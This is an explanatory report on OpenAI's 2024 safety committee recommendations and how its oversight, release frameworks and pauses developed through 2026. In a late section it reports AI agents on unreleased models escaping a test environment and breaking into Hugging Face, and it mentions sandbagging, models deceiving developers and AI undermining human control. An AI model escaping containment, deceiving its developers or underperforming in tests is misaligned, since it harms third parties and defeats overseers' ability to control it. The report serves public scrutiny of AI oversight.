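# OpenAI's September 2024 safety and security recommendations and what came of them

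## How the 2024 review came about and what the post says

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI published *An update on our safety & security practices*, a short post about how it would oversee the safety and security of its AI models. The post was the public result of a 90-day review by the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. It covers five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a unified framework for developing and monitoring models. OpenAI said it was adopting the committee's recommendations in all five.

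In 2024 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, which dated from 2019, and it kept control when OpenAI restructured the business in October 2025. The nonprofit's board, which had an independent majority, was responsible for holding the business to the mission of developing safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to a September 2024 TIME article. Employees and investors revolted, Altman soon returned, and the directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever resigned from the board.

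### May 2024: the departures and the new committee

Sutskever was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and he and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which researched ways to keep AI systems under human control if they came to surpass human intelligence. Both men left the company within hours of each other in mid-May 2024, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after creating it, and moved some of its members to other groups, as Carrier Management (2024) noted. Leike wrote in a public post that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) and many other outlets quoted. The same month, OpenAI faced criticism for exit agreements under which departing employees would lose their vested equity if they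 criticised the company. OpenAI replied that it had never enforced those terms and would remove them.

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced that its board had formed the Safety and Security Committee and that the company had begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other members were five senior employees: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Matt Knight, the head of security; and the leaders of three safety groups, John Schulman (alignment science), Lilian Weng (safety systems) and Aleksander Madry (preparedness).

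So six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, the company whose processes they were reviewing. OpenAI named two former cybersecurity officials as outside advisers: Rob Joyce, who already advised it on security, and John Carlin.

The committee had 90 days to "evaluate and further develop" OpenAI's processes and safeguards, and would then take its recommendations to the full board. After the board reviewed them, OpenAI would publish an update on those it had adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". OpenAI had therefore not promised to disclose any recommendations the board rejected, and it could decide how much detail to give about the rest.

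The first reactions were cool. IT Brew repeated TechCrunch's description of the members as company insiders, and Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, expected Altman's place on the committee to draw scrutiny, given what Leike had just said. Morris also presented the committee as a replacement for the Superalignment team, which is not quite right, because the team researched how to control future AI systems, while the committee reviewed procedures and advised the board. In Carrier Management's report, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the committee marked the end of OpenAI's move from something like a nonprofit to a commercial entity and should help streamline product development.

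Two more directors joined during the review. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models, joined the board and the committee on 8 August, when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment. Kolter, who later became the committee's chair, was therefore present for only the last 18 of the review's 90 days.

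### Letters from Congress

While the committee worked, OpenAI's safety record drew political attention. In June, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, cited that report in a letter to OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements.

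Five U.S. senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions and a deadline of 13 August. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its public commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, citing a Fortune report that the company had never fulfilled it. Several questions dealt with employees, including whether OpenAI would give up non-disparagement agreements and any other terms that could punish people for speaking out, such as keeping them from selling their shares. Others concerned the theft of models by foreign adversaries, testing by independent experts before release, access for US government agencies to the next model before deployment, and monitoring after release. In the eighth question, which came closest to what followed in September, the senators asked whether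 OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered within ten days. According to NDTV (2024), Kwon wrote that OpenAI would keep to the 20 percent pledge "over multiple years" and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. He also cited the committee's review, then unfinished, as evidence of the company's seriousness. About a week later, OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment without mentioning the senators. The same day, The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported another letter, in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about whistleblower protections and conflicts of interest to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary".

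### The five areas of the September 2024 post

OpenAI published the post 111 days after forming the committee. The post's wording ranges from definite ("will become") to tentative ("carefully evaluating"), and anyone checking later what the company did must first account for that difference.

| Area | What OpenAI committed to | Its wording | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | An independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members | "will become" | Decision |
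| Governance | Oversight of model launches by the committee and the full board, with power to hold back a release over safety concerns | "having the authority to delay" | Decision |
| Governance | Briefings by company leadership on the safety evaluations of major releases | "will be briefed" | Decision |
| Governance | Regular reports to the committee and board on model assessments and on monitoring after release | "will continue to receive" | Decision |
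| Security | Tighter division of internal information, so that each employee can reach less of it | "are pursuing" | Under way |
| Security | More staff for round-the-clock security operations | "are pursuing" | Under way |
| Security | Further investment in securing research and product infrastructure | "are pursuing" | Under way |
| Security | An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which AI companies would exchange warnings about security threats | "carefully evaluating" | Intention |
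| Transparency | More ways to share and explain safety work | "will look for" | Intention |
| Outside organisations | More independent testing of OpenAI's systems | "will explore" | Intention |
| Outside organisations | Industry-wide safety standards | "will lead the push" | Intention |
| Outside organisations | New collaborations with third-party safety organisations and non-governmental labs on model assessments | "already developing" | Under way |
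| Outside organisations | A study with Los Alamos National Laboratory of how scientists can use AI safely in biological research | "working with" | Under way |
| Outside organisations | Research agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes | "recently reached" | Decision |
| Unified framework | One safety and security framework with clear success criteria for launches, subject to the committee's approval | "to establish" | Under way |
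| Unified framework | A reorganisation of the research, safety and policy teams | "reorganized" | Decision |

Four of the six decisions concern governance, and OpenAI had already carried out the other two by the time it published the post. Only one sentence of the passage on transparency states what OpenAI intends to do. The rest describes system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that OpenAI already published with its models. OpenAI set no deadline, budget or staffing level in the post, and it promised "clearly defined success criteria" for launches without giving any.

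The board's oversight predated the September changes. A week before it formed the committee, OpenAI (2024) had published a list of ten safety practices for the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Under the tenth practice, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations, company leadership made the final decision, and the board exercised oversight. In September OpenAI added a standing committee without executives, regular briefings for it, and an explicit authority to delay a launch. OpenAI did not specify whether the committee could stop a launch alone, since it gave the oversight of launches to the committee "along with the full board".

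The change on security was smaller. In May, OpenAI was already restricting access to training environments and valuable secrets to those who needed it, paying outsiders to find flaws and testing its own defences. The measures under way in September extended those practices, and the only new idea was the possible ISAC. Outside testing changed a little more. OpenAI had used more than 70 external experts to look for risks in GPT-4o, and in September it wrote about assessments by independent organisations and agreements with two governments' institutes. OpenAI also already had a Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. The integrated framework it promised in September was new mainly because the committee would have to approve it.

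The September post omits two of the May commitments. At the end of the May list, OpenAI had acknowledged that in the long run it would need security that could withstand attacks by sophisticated states, and that it would need to set aside more time for safety testing before major launches. In September it described only a "risk-based approach" to security that would change with the threats, and it did not mention testing time. The second omission is odder, because the Washington Post had reported on the lack of testing time between May and September.

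The post is OpenAI's own summary. The company did not publish the committee's report, so outside readers cannot tell which weaknesses the committee found, what evidence it used, or whether the board rejected anything. OpenAI identifies no failing in its earlier practice in the post. It gives one example of the committee's work, which is that the committee and the board had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a new model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI did not report what the committee concluded.

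### Reactions in September 2024

Altman's name does not appear in the post, but much of the coverage led with his departure from the committee. TIME opened with it and reported that Taylor and the company's technical experts were also leaving. Morris (2024) reported the removal alongside the committee's change from an advisory body to one that could delay launches, and interpreted it as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest, in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Engadget did the same in *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Varghese, writing for Reuters, gave more space to the ISAC and the security staffing in *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*.

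Some outlets doubted the word "independent". *OpenAI founds independent body*, from the German technology site heise online, called the committee "(almost) independent". It also said, mistakenly, that the committee would have 90 days to act on safety concerns. The 90 days were the length of the review, and OpenAI put no time limit on a delay. TIME recalled that Toner and McCauley, the former directors, had argued in the Economist in May that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable". They wrote before the post was published, so they were judging boards policing AI companies in general rather than these recommendations.

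The day after the post appeared, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from four former insiders of AI companies, two of them from OpenAI. Nobody in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing mentions OpenAI's committee or its recommendations, and the testimony is evidence about the problems the review was supposed to address.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner wrote that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Asked for examples, she described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft were meant to coordinate on safety. She told the senators that in that body's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the joint board's approval. The case is relevant to any committee with power over launches because it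 shows a commercial partner bypassing one. Toner did, however, call the idea behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework good and the company's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute excellent in principle, though she said much would depend on timing and access.

Saunders (2024) was harsher in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He had worked on the Superalignment team and resigned in February 2024. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In answer to a question, he said the company often set a release date and then fitted the safety work to it. His account describes OpenAI before the review, and he could not have seen whether the new measures helped. He told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving", but he and other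 employees who had resigned doubted that the company would be ready in time.

Toner and Saunders both wanted Congress to write rules instead of relying on the companies. Toner proposed mandatory audits for some AI systems and a federal authority to license the auditors. Saunders asked for compulsory third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. OpenAI had promised the day before to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing.

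## The board committee and its power to delay a model

The September 2024 post gave a previously advisory committee the power to hold back a model. It named four directors, Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who were the committee's only known members until the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

### From briefing to delay

According to OpenAI's post, staff test a new model, leadership briefs the committee on the results, and the committee can delay the release until the company deals with its concerns. The committee also receives reports and has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

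The committee gets most of its information about a model from management and relies on management to carry out a delay, since it does not run anything itself. A delay therefore requires management to brief the committee candidly and then comply with its decision.

OpenAI offered o1 as the first example of this oversight, but the dates make it a poor one. The company released o1-preview, the first version of the model, on 12 September 2024. The nonprofit board defined the committee's authority in a written consent (a resolution that directors sign without holding a meeting) on 15 September, and OpenAI published the post the next day. OpenAI gave no date for the committee's review of the model. Before the launch, the committee was an advisory body that, as far as the public record shows, still included Altman and other executives, and a review after the launch would have been too late to delay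 it.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", without mentioning the full board. The September post had said that the committee held that authority "along with the full board". Altman sits on the full board, so a committee that needed its agreement would be much weaker than one that could act alone.

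### The agreements with California and Delaware

Until October 2025 these were OpenAI's own rules, and its board could presumably have revoked them. That changed because OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure. In December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have kept no control over safety and instead run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and advocates from two nonprofits, opposed the plan.

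The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee charities. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, and it made 20 commitments so that they would not object to the rest of its recapitalization plan. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized."

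The fullest public text on the committee's power is the memorandum of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Neither side can end it alone, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofit, rather than the company, signed it, so the company's duties come from its own charter and its contracts with the nonprofit.

Under paragraph 8, the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers the committee's members. On everything else, including lobbying, the directors may still balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain expressed regret about this.

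If only the mission counts, its wording matters. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" had been removed. The change probably has little legal effect. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to a tax form, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still described the mission as including the "safe development" of AGI.

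Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit, with the powers in the written consent of September 2024. These include "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the businesses it controls. Because the company now has its own board and the nonprofit no longer manages the business directly, the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. It is hard to tell from outside how far this right extends, because the paragraph ties it to "current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI has not described that practice in detail or published the consent or the contract. Bonta's office is to receive a copy of the contract.

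Paragraph 10 of the memorandum covers the committee's chair, Kolter, by name. He may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He receives the information that directors regularly get, plus any other information they receive on safety and security.

The committee's strongest power is in paragraph 11, which lets it require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Risk thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards, so the committee can stop a model that meets those rules. The paragraph does not require the full board to agree. OpenAI also represented to California that the committee already "has" this authority, which suggests that the September 2024 post described the written consent loosely, though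 only the consent itself could confirm this.

Under paragraph 11, the nonprofit must give California advance notice before changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's approval. The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, so whether it could also stop a training run or an internal test depends on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures".

Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So on paper, the committee could have its own staff if the nonprofit's board wanted that.

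### What Kolter has disclosed

When the agreements came out, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In an interview days later, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as requesting delays "until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He did say that it looked beyond catastrophic risks to issues such as the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

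Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and others over its turn towards profit, and Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had also held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority. The jury later sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

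Kolter's testimony in court partly answers Weissman. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, rates OpenAI as compliant on the halting power because of it. The informal delays may be more informative, since they suggest that the company normally waits for the committee's review before it launches a model.

It is not publicly known which two models the committee delayed, when, for how long or over what concern, or whether either delay came after the restructuring. Kolter spoke of requests both times, although the memorandum lets the committee "require" measures. The public record contains no case in which the committee had to insist, and management may have agreed to every request so far.

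### The objection that the committee is not independent

Most of the committee's members also help to govern the company it oversees. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and before Christiano's appointment Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not. The three who sit on both must act for the mission alone as directors of the nonprofit, but must weigh investors' interests on most business questions as directors of the company. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt in 2025 that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart.

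Commercial ties add to the worry. In its 2026 report, Not For Private Gain listed six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having business links to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the committee. He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, adds that D'Angelo held a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion deal with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The other committee members, Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman, are not on Not For Private Gain's list, so the objection about commercial ties is stronger against the board as a whole than against the committee.

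The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. It held 26 percent after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this interest could bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 forbids the directors from acting on such a motive, but an outsider would struggle to prove that they had.

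The committee's limited capacity may be the bigger problem, since its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the resources it reasonably needs but does not set a staffing level for the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it treats staffing the committee as a requirement.

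OpenAI's answers are mostly in the agreements. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. These protections are fairly weak, because the company's board decides who counts as independent, and the company's chief compliance officer gives the training together with outside lawyers. The mission-only rule, Kolter's position outside the company's board, and his testimony that management had not resisted are stronger answers.

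At the same trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. The question was about research staff, so an answer about where research happens does not prove this on its own. But Taylor credited the company alone with ensuring safety, although the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

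### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also stayed on as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment and government experience would strengthen the board's oversight.

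Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) was more sombre. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, but warned that these were subjective estimates. He thought that AI might soon automate AI research and so speed up its own development, and that current training methods might give AI systems a motive to undermine human control. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices. He added that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way, because its proceedings are confidential.

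Christiano's appointment may also satisfy paragraph 14 of the memorandum. It required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board. If it means someone who is a director when the year ends, his appointment met the requirement seven weeks before the deadline.

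The second reading is more likely. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary does not use the word "current" and describes the condition as two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. Critics had no reason to be lenient, but Not For Private Gain had expected a new appointment to meet the condition, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's did, though it calls this the bare minimum. The OpenAI Foundation wrote only that his appointment "builds on" the structure agreed with the states.

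Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. If the committee's three other members have all stayed on, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

### The July 2026 incident and the annual report

The hardest test of this oversight so far came in July 2026, when AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had seen warning signs in the preceding weeks but had continued or resumed its tests. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about those signs, and Not For Private Gain could not establish that the committee had any part in the decisions. After the incident, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

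One possible explanation is that the committee's routine work is tied to launches, so a risky internal test might never reach it. But the memorandum gives the committee a wider remit, covering "model development and deployment". OpenAI has not explained which decisions it considers safety and security matters, so outsiders cannot tell whether management should have brought these tests to the committee.

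Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, sued on 16 November 2026. He named both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The claims Xinhua lists rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. An OpenAI spokesman said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

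Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which would be an obvious place to explain what the committee did. The paragraph sets no date, but on a natural reading the first report was due in late October 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when the committee had delayed models, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of the events before the July incident. The coalition also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. No report had come out when the coalition wrote in early September, and none appears to have come out by early December.

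## Release rules and published safety reports

The power to delay a model is easier to use when everyone knows in advance which tests the model must pass. In the September 2024 post, OpenAI promised an integrated framework with "clearly defined success criteria", subject to the committee's approval, and more ways of explaining its safety work. These promises overlap because the tests used to decide whether to release a model also make up much of its system card.

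### What became of the integrated framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published anything it presented as the integrated framework. The closest match is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers safety and security together, with requirements for preventing misuse, keeping a model under control and protecting it from theft. But the committee's recommendation is not among the four reasons OpenAI gives for the revision. The committee also has no formal role in approving the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews proposed changes, and company leadership decides. The committee may have approved version 2 in private, though OpenAI does not mention any such approval in the document.

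Version 2 has vaguer success criteria than the framework it replaced. Under the original framework of December 2023, staff scored each model's risk after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* of February 2025. Version 2 has no such scores, and OpenAI may release a model with dangerous capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

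OpenAI made the change because it had come to consider the old method, rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, flawed. It now wanted evidence about each safeguard. That is probably better science, but it is harder for outsiders to check because staff must set a target for how well each safeguard should work, and the framework contains no such targets.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

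OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, and sets two thresholds for each. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
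| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

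A model rated High needs tighter security during development. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards in April 2025, so its rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

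OpenAI also researches five other capabilities but has not set thresholds for them. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and sandbagging (performing worse in tests than in real use). Version 2 dropped persuasion, which the original had tracked, because OpenAI thought that society-wide measures and its usage policies would handle it better.

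A release decision starts with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that is treated as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends a launch, more testing or stronger safeguards.

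The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore an expert adviser to management but only a weak check on it.

OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. "The Board" holds the power to reverse a decision, and no launch has to wait for the committee's approval. This is well short of the halting power that OpenAI described to California in October 2025. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the framework still did not reflect that power or the new corporate structure, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

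The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Its launch criteria still depend partly on what competitors do.

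### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach High in cybersecurity, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting harmfully on its own, for example by deceiving its developers. The accusation mattered legally because SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

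OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the adjacent list of safeguards sets no condition about autonomy. It requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model reaches High in any tracked category. The critics therefore have the better case on the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that "it doesn't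 look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI has a better argument on the substance. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, so a report making that case might have satisfied the rule. But the report would have needed good evidence, and OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

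California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, it explained what its rule meant in the report on the model that the rule was supposed to constrain. "Clearly defined" criteria should have settled the rule's meaning before the launch.

### A second framework for the regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its "Safety & Security Framework" under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The name "Safety & Security Framework" closely resembles the one in the September 2024 post, and the word "summary" suggests that a fuller version exists, but OpenAI does not link either to the committee's recommendation.

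Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and made four main comparisons:

- The Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at Critical. The newer document has no explicit equivalent, although it makes continued development depend on an acceptable level of risk.
- OpenAI "will" work with outside testers under the older framework and "may" seek their input under the newer one. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the older promise applies only when OpenAI thinks a launch warrants such testing and finds it feasible.
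- The older framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging thresholds and safeguards. In the newer one the group mostly supplies recommendations, though OpenAI refers readers to the older document for details of who decides.
- The newer framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

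The last difference is the most serious, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased.

The newer framework is stricter in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories, though OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the company had not formally withdrawn any of its older promises.

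The critics' concern is stronger as a point about enforcement. A company that breaks its own SB 53 framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework, the state could fine the company for breaking the looser promises in it, but perhaps not the stricter ones in the older document. For instance, the newer document has no specific counterpart to the requirement at issue over GPT-5.3-Codex.

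The newer document does not give the committee the approval role promised in 2024 either. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and the company presents material ones to the committee "for oversight".

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it had one. By August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and a slower pace of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

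According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued some Astra work that met the new security requirements. It also required a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computing. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework no longer suited the systems it was building and that it would rewrite the framework.

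OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. It had not yet published the rewritten framework. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, "at the moment of need".

OpenAI can answer that its rule was to halt until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it did specify some. The rule does not require the safeguards to be in the framework itself. This may comply with the letter of the rule, but OpenAI chose the standard while under pressure to resume work on the model, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the safeguards with.

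OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra. In September it also decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI may have meant the safeguards for a Critical model, or a standard of behaviour that isn't in the framework. It described the decision as its own, which fits the rule that leadership decides, but it is unclear whether the committee asked for it. This case was not one of the two formal delays Kolter testified about, because he testified in May. Still, OpenAI held back a flagship model for safety reasons and said so publicly, which is better evidence that its process can stop a launch than anything in the framework's text.

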